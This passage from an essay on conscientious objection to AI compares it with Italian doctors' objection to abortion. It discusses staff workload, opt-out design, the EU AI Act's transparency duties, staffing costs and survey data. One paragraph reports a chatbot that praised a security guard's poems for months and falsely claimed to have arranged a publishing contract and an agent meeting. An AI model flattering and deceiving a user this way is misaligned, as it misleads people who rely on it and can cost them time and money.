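The ministry may still be right that better organisation would solve much of the problem. Italy could have enough willing doctors overall and still leave a woman in Isernia province, Molise, with no provider nearby. In 2023, eleven hospitals and clinics performed abortions although none of their own gynaecologists was willing, which the ministry explains by regions moving staff. Other hospitals have apparently had less help. Of 168 hospitals surveyed in 2022 by the Luca Coscioni Association, which campaigns for abortion rights, 31 had only objecting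 staff (ANSA, 2022). The European Committee of Social Rights (2014), which monitors a European treaty, found that Italy had violated the right to health because its authorities had not made up for the shortage of willing staff.

Some people would limit the number of objectors instead. *Quotas*, which defends this approach, notes that at least 22 European countries allow conscientious objection and that there is little evidence that it restricts access to abortion where objectors are few. A hospital with a quota could hire a willing doctor once it had too many objectors. This would have prevented the situation in Molise, but hospitals would turn away some applicants because of their beliefs.

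### The work left to colleagues

When some staff refuse a task, the others have to do more of it. Charrier, Bo and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of conscientious objection on voluntary abortion in Italy*, measured this extra work by dividing the workload of each willing gynaecologist by what it would be if everyone took a share. If a fraction *s* of the staff refuse, the result is:

*extra workload = 1 / (1 − s)*

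Each additional refusal adds more work for the remaining colleagues than the one before. If 5% refuse, each of the others does only about 5% more work. If half refuse, each does twice as much. At Italy's refusal rate of 57.1%, each does 2.3 times as much, and at Molise's rate of 91.7%, 12 times as much.

*Conscientious objection and voluntary abortion in Italy* (Koumantakis and Charrier, 2026) compared the load on gynaecologists willing to perform abortions with waiting times from 1997 to 2022. In 13 of Italy's 21 regions and autonomous provinces, a heavier load was associated with fewer abortions within 14 days and with later abortions. These are correlations for whole regions, so they cannot show what happened to a particular woman. Wider use of abortion pills was associated with shorter waits, probably because pills need less staff time than surgery.

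The extra work may also create more objectors. A gynaecologist whose colleagues all refuse may spend much of her time on abortions, and could object just to avoid this. In 2016, 27.5% of Italians attended a place of worship weekly, compared with the 71% of gynaecologists who objected. Some non-religious doctors have moral objections too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that career considerations also play a part. In 2016 the European Committee of Social Rights published a second decision against Italy, finding that doctors who performed abortions suffered disadvantages at work.

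Similar pressure could arise among people who work with AI. Suppose ten caseworkers check decisions that software has drafted. If one refuses, the other nine do about 11% more checking, and if five refuse, the remaining five do twice as much. Checking a machine's drafts all day is tedious, so colleagues may be tempted to object too. The manager could remove that temptation by giving objectors an equal amount of other work, such as deciding complicated claims by hand. The law may not require this, since *Groff* gives colleagues' extra work little weight by itself.

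Most people who refuse AI do not have this motive, because refusing gives them more work. Erin Maus writes her code by hand, and David Durman edits grant applications without AI. The pressure will come mainly from jobs in which AI does the interesting part and people correct its output.

### Objectors who serve the public

Ploug and Holm defend a patient's right to refuse AI in her own diagnosis. Her refusal leaves other patients free to use it, but a doctor who refuses AI makes that choice for everyone he treats. Teachers, nurses and clerks who refuse also choose for the people they serve, so institutions have more reason to limit their refusals than those of pupils, patients and claimants.

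In many cases a professional can refuse without harming anyone. A history teacher who will not use a chatbot to plan lessons can plan them himself, and his pupils probably won't notice. A benefits clerk who decides claims by hand may take longer, but his manager can give him fewer claims. If the software is the only way to release a payment and no one else is in the office, however, his refusal could leave a claimant unpaid. He would then be in much the same position as the last available gynaecologist in a hospital. The agency would have to send someone else or keep a manual procedure, and if it could do neither, he would have to release the payment or accept a different post.

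The conflict is clearest when someone needs AI to take part at all. A deaf pupil may follow lessons through automatic captions, which work only if the teacher wears a microphone. If the teacher refuses to wear one because the captioning software is AI, the pupil cannot follow the lesson. A nurse on a night shift may need a translation app to talk to a patient who speaks only Tigrinya. A refusal in either case resembles the gynaecologist's, because the objector withholds what the other person needs. A school or hospital should not allow it unless it can supply something equally good, such as a human captioner or an interpreter. New York's moratorium on AI in schools sets the same limit by letting pupils keep the assistive technology in their disability plans.

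The Tigrinya speaker might also have the most reason to want a human interpreter. AI systems tend to translate less reliably between languages with little available text, and a mistake about a medicine could be dangerous. A federal rule from 2024 required health providers to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical texts. She should therefore get an interpreter when one is available and the app when none is, regardless of the nurse's convictions.

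Nurses have so far criticised AI mostly on behalf of patients. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, published principles on AI in 2024 that included a right to exercise professional judgement. A nurse might ignore a sepsis warning because she has examined the patient and thinks the software is wrong. She would accept a warning she thought was right, so she is not a conscientious objector in the strict sense, and a conscience law would be a poor way to protect her. She needs authority to overrule the software, which would also benefit her patients.

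### Objectors who depend on the service

Claimants, patients and pupils who refuse AI bear most of the burden themselves, usually by waiting longer, as Americans who file paper tax returns sometimes do. It is reasonable for an objector to accept some delay if a caseworker needs more time than an AI agent. The delay is harder to justify if the agency has understaffed the human line so that people give up.

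Claimants who refuse to use AI can also lengthen the queue for others. Suppose an agency's staff can take 60 calls a day, and 55 people call each day because they have a speech impairment the AI cannot understand or a problem it cannot solve. If another ten people call because they object to AI, the backlog grows by five calls a day. The agency could add about an hour of staff time a day, which would cost little. If it won't, it could take urgent calls first, whether or not the caller is an objector. It should not automatically put objectors last, because someone who believes that talking to AI is a sin has, as she sees it, no more choice than a caller the AI cannot understand.

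### Who can buy a way out

In Italy, women with a university education were the most likely to have an abortion outside their own region, perhaps because they knew more about where to go or could more easily pay for the journey. *The “architecture of distancing”* (2026) argues that the burdens of objection in Italy fall disproportionately on people with less money, because travel takes money and information. This argument does not depend on the paper's estimate that 21,000 women a year have to leave their region for an abortion, which looks much too high, since the ministry counted only 3,451 such abortions in 2023.

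AI could divide people in a similar way. If a public school replaces a weekly session with an AI tutor, families that object can hire a teacher if they are wealthy, but poor families must accept the AI or let the child miss the lessons. The same would happen if an agency charged for a human caseworker. Families who leave for private alternatives also have less reason to campaign for human staff in the public service, so those who remain may find it harder to keep those staff. A free human alternative avoids this, so the second camp has a strong reason to oppose charging for it.

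Poorer people who do not object to AI may also end up with more of it than they would choose. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that disadvantaged people are the least able to recover when AI steers them wrongly, because they have fewer trusted advisers and less room for mistakes. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it is plausible for benefits. A claimant with an accountant in the family can have a wrong answer corrected, while someone with only the AI agent may miss a deadline.

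There appears to be little data on who refuses AI, as opposed to who does not use it. In a Pew survey from early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of people with no education beyond high school. These figures are nearly two years old, and most of the non-users were probably not objectors. Still, they suggest that if an agency makes refusal slow or inconvenient, much of the burden may fall on older and less educated people, whatever their reasons for avoiding the AI. An agency could check this by comparing the ages and postcodes of people who ask for a caseworker with those of everyone else who contacts it, without asking anyone what they believe.

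## How opt-outs work when AI is used everywhere

A claimant can opt out of AI only if she knows it is handling her case and the agency still employs caseworkers. Both conditions become harder to meet as institutions use AI for more of their work, so a right to refuse could remain in law for years after it has stopped working in practice.

### Finding out that AI is involved

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of chatbots, AI agents and similar systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be told at the start of the first interaction. The duty covers systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with a person. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that the Commission also applies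 it to AI agents that can deal with people while making appointments, negotiating or buying things. Suppliers can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that she was talking to AI, but the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

This would partly help a woman in an EU country who keeps the Gur rule. She would hear at once that the voice on the helpline was a machine and could hang up before talking to it, but Article 50 does not entitle her to talk to a person instead.

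The rule does much less for people whom AI is used to assess. Article 50 does not require a benefits office to tell claimants about software that ranks their claims in the background, because the software does not interact with them. The duty also does not apply when a caseworker reads out an AI-generated answer, because the AI is then communicating through a human intermediary. EU data protection law separately requires notice of decisions covered by its Article 22, but that article does not cover decisions that a caseworker has genuinely considered.

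People who object to AI's output depend on other duties. Suppliers must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. This duty does not cover material that stays within an industrial process such as film production, unless it is the final output, so a European counterpart of the film worker could not rely on the marks to find out which images he could edit. It does not cover source code either, so someone in Erin Maus's position in Europe could not rely on it when reviewing a colleague's work. Institutions must also label AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance. A benefits office could therefore publish an AI-written guide without a label once an official had checked it.

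Notices also become less useful as AI spreads. An objector who sees the same notice on every helpline and form learns only that AI is hard to avoid. She needs to know what the AI does at each step and which steps she can complete another way.

### Software with AI built in

The University of Kentucky, David Durman's employer, has adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant across its campus. Mollman quotes Microsoft's claim of "100% deployment", and Microsoft reports in a sponsored article that more than 70,000 students and employees have access. The University of Kentucky's *Microsoft Copilot now available for UK students, faculty and staff* (2026) tells people who want a licence to request one through an online portal. "Deployment" therefore meant that everyone could have the tool, and Durman could refuse it by not requesting a licence.

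Opting out is harder at the university's hospitals, where clinicians can use Dragon Copilot to transcribe appointments. One emergency doctor told Microsoft that it lets him focus completely on his patients. The clinician chooses whether to use it, but it also records what the patient says, so a patient who objects has to know it is on and ask the clinician to switch it off.

Much everyday software includes AI features that users did not ask for. In a poll described in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, a young man complained about AI in Google searches and wrote, "I have no option to not use it". A woman had changed her search engine and personal email provider to avoid such features. Employees cannot change the email system at work. They can turn the AI off if the supplier allows it, and otherwise they have to go without the software.

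Whether built-in AI troubles an objector's conscience depends on her reason for objecting. Someone who follows the Gur rule is not conversing with a search engine when it displays a summary she did not ask for. Durman can scroll past the summary and judge the underlying pages himself, so he still does his own reasoning. But an objector who is worried about AI's electricity use cannot prevent it by ignoring the summary, because the search engine has already generated it.

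Institutions can do more than individuals to secure an opt-out. A university buying software for 33,000 employees can make an off switch a condition of the contract, while one research administrator can only write to the supplier. But even large customers have limited power. For example, Google told the Los Angeles schools to opt in to AI or lose its search engine. An off switch is also harder to provide once AI does the software's main job. An employer can turn off an assistant that suggests email replies and still have an email system, but if AI draws up the staff rota and nobody remembers how to do it by hand, the employer can't turn it off without losing the rota.

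### Fewer callers and fewer staff

The cost per call rises as fewer people ask to speak to a person, just as it does in a small office. The table is for an office that handles 100,000 contacts a year, with the same assumptions as before about pay, hours, call length and the three advisers needed to keep a phone line open all week. The figures are only illustrative.

| Share who ask for a person | Calls a year | Cost per call if the line stays open all week | Adviser hours a week if the office spends only A$15 per call |
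|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | A$16 | 138 |
| 5% | 5,000 | A$38 | 35 |
| 1% | 1,000 | A$188 | 7 |

If 1% of people ask to speak to a person, the office must either pay A$188 per call or open the line only about one day a week. Smaller teams also mean longer waits, even when each adviser is no busier. Under the standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, callers wait 28 minutes on average for a single adviser who is busy two-thirds of the time, but less than three minutes for a team of five who are equally busy.

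Long waits then lead people who only mildly prefer a person to give up and use the AI, so the office sees less demand and cuts more staff. This could continue until the only people still waiting are those who believe that using AI is wrong, even though nobody decided to abolish the human service.

The office pays the same total whether 1% or 5% of people call, because it needs three advisers in both cases. If the share falls from 5% to 1%, a manager who watches only the cost per call will think the service has become five times as expensive, though its budget has not changed. Conscientious objectors therefore benefit from callers who just dislike chatbots, since those callers help justify keeping the line open. Asking people to take an extra step before they reach a caseworker reduces the number of calls, but below a certain point fewer calls save no money and make the line easier to close.

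### How many people would refuse

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample whether they would refuse AI for reasons of conscience. Existing surveys measure non-use, reluctance or distrust, and their results depend heavily on the question asked.

Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 51% never used chatbots, and that 40% of those, or about a fifth of all adults, thought they were not at all likely to start within a year. Pew offered non-users five possible reasons, and most cited lack of interest or concerns about privacy or accuracy. The list did not include moral or religious objections, so the survey cannot show how many non-users were conscientious objectors.

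*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports that 222 of 373 Italian non-users had deliberately chosen not to use chatbots, while the others did not know about them or could not use them. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), some of the scientists who gave ethical reasons for avoiding AI cited its harm to the environment (25 comments) or the way companies build and use it (24). One scientist with a moral objection would still use AI under enough pressure, writing, "I will only use AI tools if I am desperate".

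Reluctance also varies with the task. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American citizens, found that 20% had never used AI to look up an answer and would not consider it. The figure was 37% for help with work, 52% for writing an email and 72% for therapy. A benefits office that uses AI to give its opening hours should expect far fewer refusals than one that uses AI to ask claimants about their mental health.

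The best evidence of what people do comes from a hiring experiment. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Nearly four in five of those given a choice took the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, which suggests convenience as a possible reason, since applicants could book AI interviews sooner. The remaining fifth or so chose a person anyway. These applicants wanted customer service jobs, and people dealing with a tax office may choose differently.

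A reasonable guess is therefore that a fifth of people would opt out of AI in a routine service that offers a person on equal terms and asks no questions. The share would probably fall towards 5% if opting out took some effort, as filing a paper tax return does in the United States. If the office required a declaration of conscience, the share might be well below 1%, given how few families in Montgomery County used the storybook opt-out. All three estimates could change quickly. NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from about half in April 2025 to 38% that November.

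### What people condemn and what they use

Many people think particular uses of AI are wrong but do not refuse them. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults to rate a sample of 100 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Hiring decisions without human review averaged 2.73, grading without human review 3.23, deciding eligibility for government benefits 3.59, and an AI robot lecturing in place of a teacher 3.72.

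The participants also ticked which of five qualities each use had: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Eriksson and colleagues then predicted each use's rating from a model fitted to the other 99, and the five qualities accounted for 91% of the variation. Some of that could be because people ticked bad qualities for uses they already disliked. When the team averaged the perceptions of supporters and opponents to remove this effect, the figure fell to a still substantial 47%.

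Two of these qualities resemble reasons that objectors give. Unnaturalness is close to the belief that AI intrudes on a place God gave to human beings, and reduced accountability is close to the belief that people must answer for their own judgements. About two-thirds of participants thought that AI hiring and AI grading reduced accountability. These concerns therefore extend beyond a few religious communities, which makes it harder to dismiss an objector as eccentric. But people who give a use of AI a low rating may still accept it, and Eriksson and colleagues leave open how far moral judgements predict what people do.

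People's behaviour often differs from their stated views. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, while 63% had used it. Some people also use AI without thinking of it as AI, for example in smartwatches and smart speakers, which Pew found 37% and 35% of Americans use (The Next Web, 2026). An institution that planned staffing from opinion surveys would therefore hire too many people. If it planned only from the number of opt-out requests, it would miss everyone who objected but did not know about the AI or could not wait.

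### Whether opt-outs speed up AI or slow it down

Supporters of AI have a reason to favour opt-outs. An office that lets the strongest opponents of AI deal with a person can introduce an AI agent with less resistance, and everyone else can try it knowing that they are free to leave. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. In its experiments, 1,951 people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to the partner they had chosen or to the other one. AI support was better only for those who had chosen it. People who feel trapped with a chatbot may therefore judge it more harshly than people who picked it, although emotional support is very different from filing a tax return.

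Opt-outs can also slow the adoption of AI, because the office must keep people who know how to do the work. In the illustration, the office handles about 400 contacts on a working day, and three advisers could take at most about 75 calls together. If the AI broke down, they could keep urgent cases moving but could not replace it. They can also notice when the AI gives wrong answers, since they still handle similar cases. A manager who wants to cut costs will object that paying these advisers prevents automation from saving money, while someone worried about dependence on AI will consider them inexpensive protection against its failures.

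An opt-out could have both effects at the same office, first helping it launch the AI agent and later stopping it from dismissing its last advisers. Which effect matters more depends on whether people keep opting out. The emotional support experiments suggest that fewer might, because contact with AI shifted people's later choices away from human support even when they had not chosen the AI. If the same happens with public services, an opt-out will mostly speed up adoption, unless a law requires the office to keep its staff when fewer people opt out.

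### The illusion of opting

A falling refusal rate could mean that people are content or that they have stopped noticing that they had a choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (May 2026) gives a philosophical argument for worrying about the second possibility. In it, Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between ways of entering a new life. A person *opts* when she faces a transformative and often irreversible decision as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She *drifts* when she gets there through small steps without realising that she is committing herself, and she *converts* when something overpowers her judgement and changes what she values. Ji argues that AI can make drift and conversion look like opting by presenting one path as the sensible choice, which the person follows without having properly considered any other.

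Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry in his spare time. A chatbot praised his poems for months, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's offices to ask for an explanation.

"Opting" in this sense has little to do with ticking a box to avoid a chatbot, and using an AI agent to change an address doesn't qualify because it is neither transformative nor irreversible. Applying Ji's argument to refusal therefore requires the further claim that many small acceptances can add up to a large commitment. For example, a town's residents might each use the AI agent because it is quicker. The office then closes its phone line, and after a few years nobody there can get a decision from a person. The residents could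 drift into this result through free choices, without any of them having chosen it.

The argument is less convincing about individual choices. About a fifth of the applicants in the hiring experiment chose a human interviewer, so institutions can offer a choice that people use. The poll respondents who complained about AI in search knew they had no choice and resented it. Conscientious objectors are probably the least likely to drift, because they have thought about what they are refusing. But they could lose their alternative if other people drift.

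Ji also offers no way to tell drift from learning. Someone who distrusted an AI agent, used it ten times and came to prefer it may have learned that it works. An office could investigate this by sending a random group of callers straight to a person for several months while the others used the AI, then asking both groups which they would prefer. If each group mostly preferred what it was given, a low refusal rate would be poor evidence that people had weighed the alternatives. If both groups preferred the AI, the worry about drift would be much weaker.

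### Opting in, opting out and asking for a person

Under an opt-in, people deal with AI only if they ask to. Kentucky's Copilot licences work this way, and it suits tools at work because objectors don't have to do anything or explain themselves. Social pressure can still weaken an opt-in, as Durman feared when colleagues and managers kept suggesting that he use AI. An opt-in is expensive for a public service, because many people who would be happy with the AI will never ask for it and staff will have to serve them.

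An opt-out makes AI the default, which saves the office more money, but it works only if people learn in time that they can opt out. An office could ask about this on the application form, before any software assesses the claim, and record the answer so that claimants do not have to repeat it at every contact. It should record only that a claimant wants to deal with a person, not why, because a list of reasons would amount to a list of religious beliefs.

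Letting people ask for a human at any point, as California's new law on customer service chatbots does, helps those who discover a problem halfway through, such as a claimant whose circumstances the AI agent keeps misunderstanding. It doesn't help anyone whose beliefs forbid talking to AI at all. It also requires staff to be available throughout the day, and whoever takes over needs to see what the claimant has already told the AI, or the claimant will have to start again.

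Benefits offices could combine the last two designs by offering a choice before the first conversation and a way out during it. They should also let people change their minds later, including those who accepted the AI at first. Ji similarly argues that institutions should help people return to paths that AI led them away from.

None of these designs is neutral if the choice affects how an institution treats the person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* considers whether an applicant's choice between an AI and a human interviewer can send a signal to the employer. A recruiter might assume that people who avoid the AI are bad with technology or have something to hide. An employer could reduce this risk by not telling recruiters whether an applicant chose her interviewer or got the one available. Even then, an objector who insisted on a human interviewer could lower her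 chances of an offer, even if nobody held her choice against her. Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive one.

Whichever design an office uses, it can protect the human service from shrinking by setting the hours when a person must be available and a maximum wait. If it ties staffing only to the number of requests, each fall in demand will justify another cut. Small offices could meet such a standard together by sharing a phone line. Ten offices that each receive 1,000 such calls a year would have 10,000 in total, enough to keep three advisers busy for most of the week at a cost of about A$19 a call.
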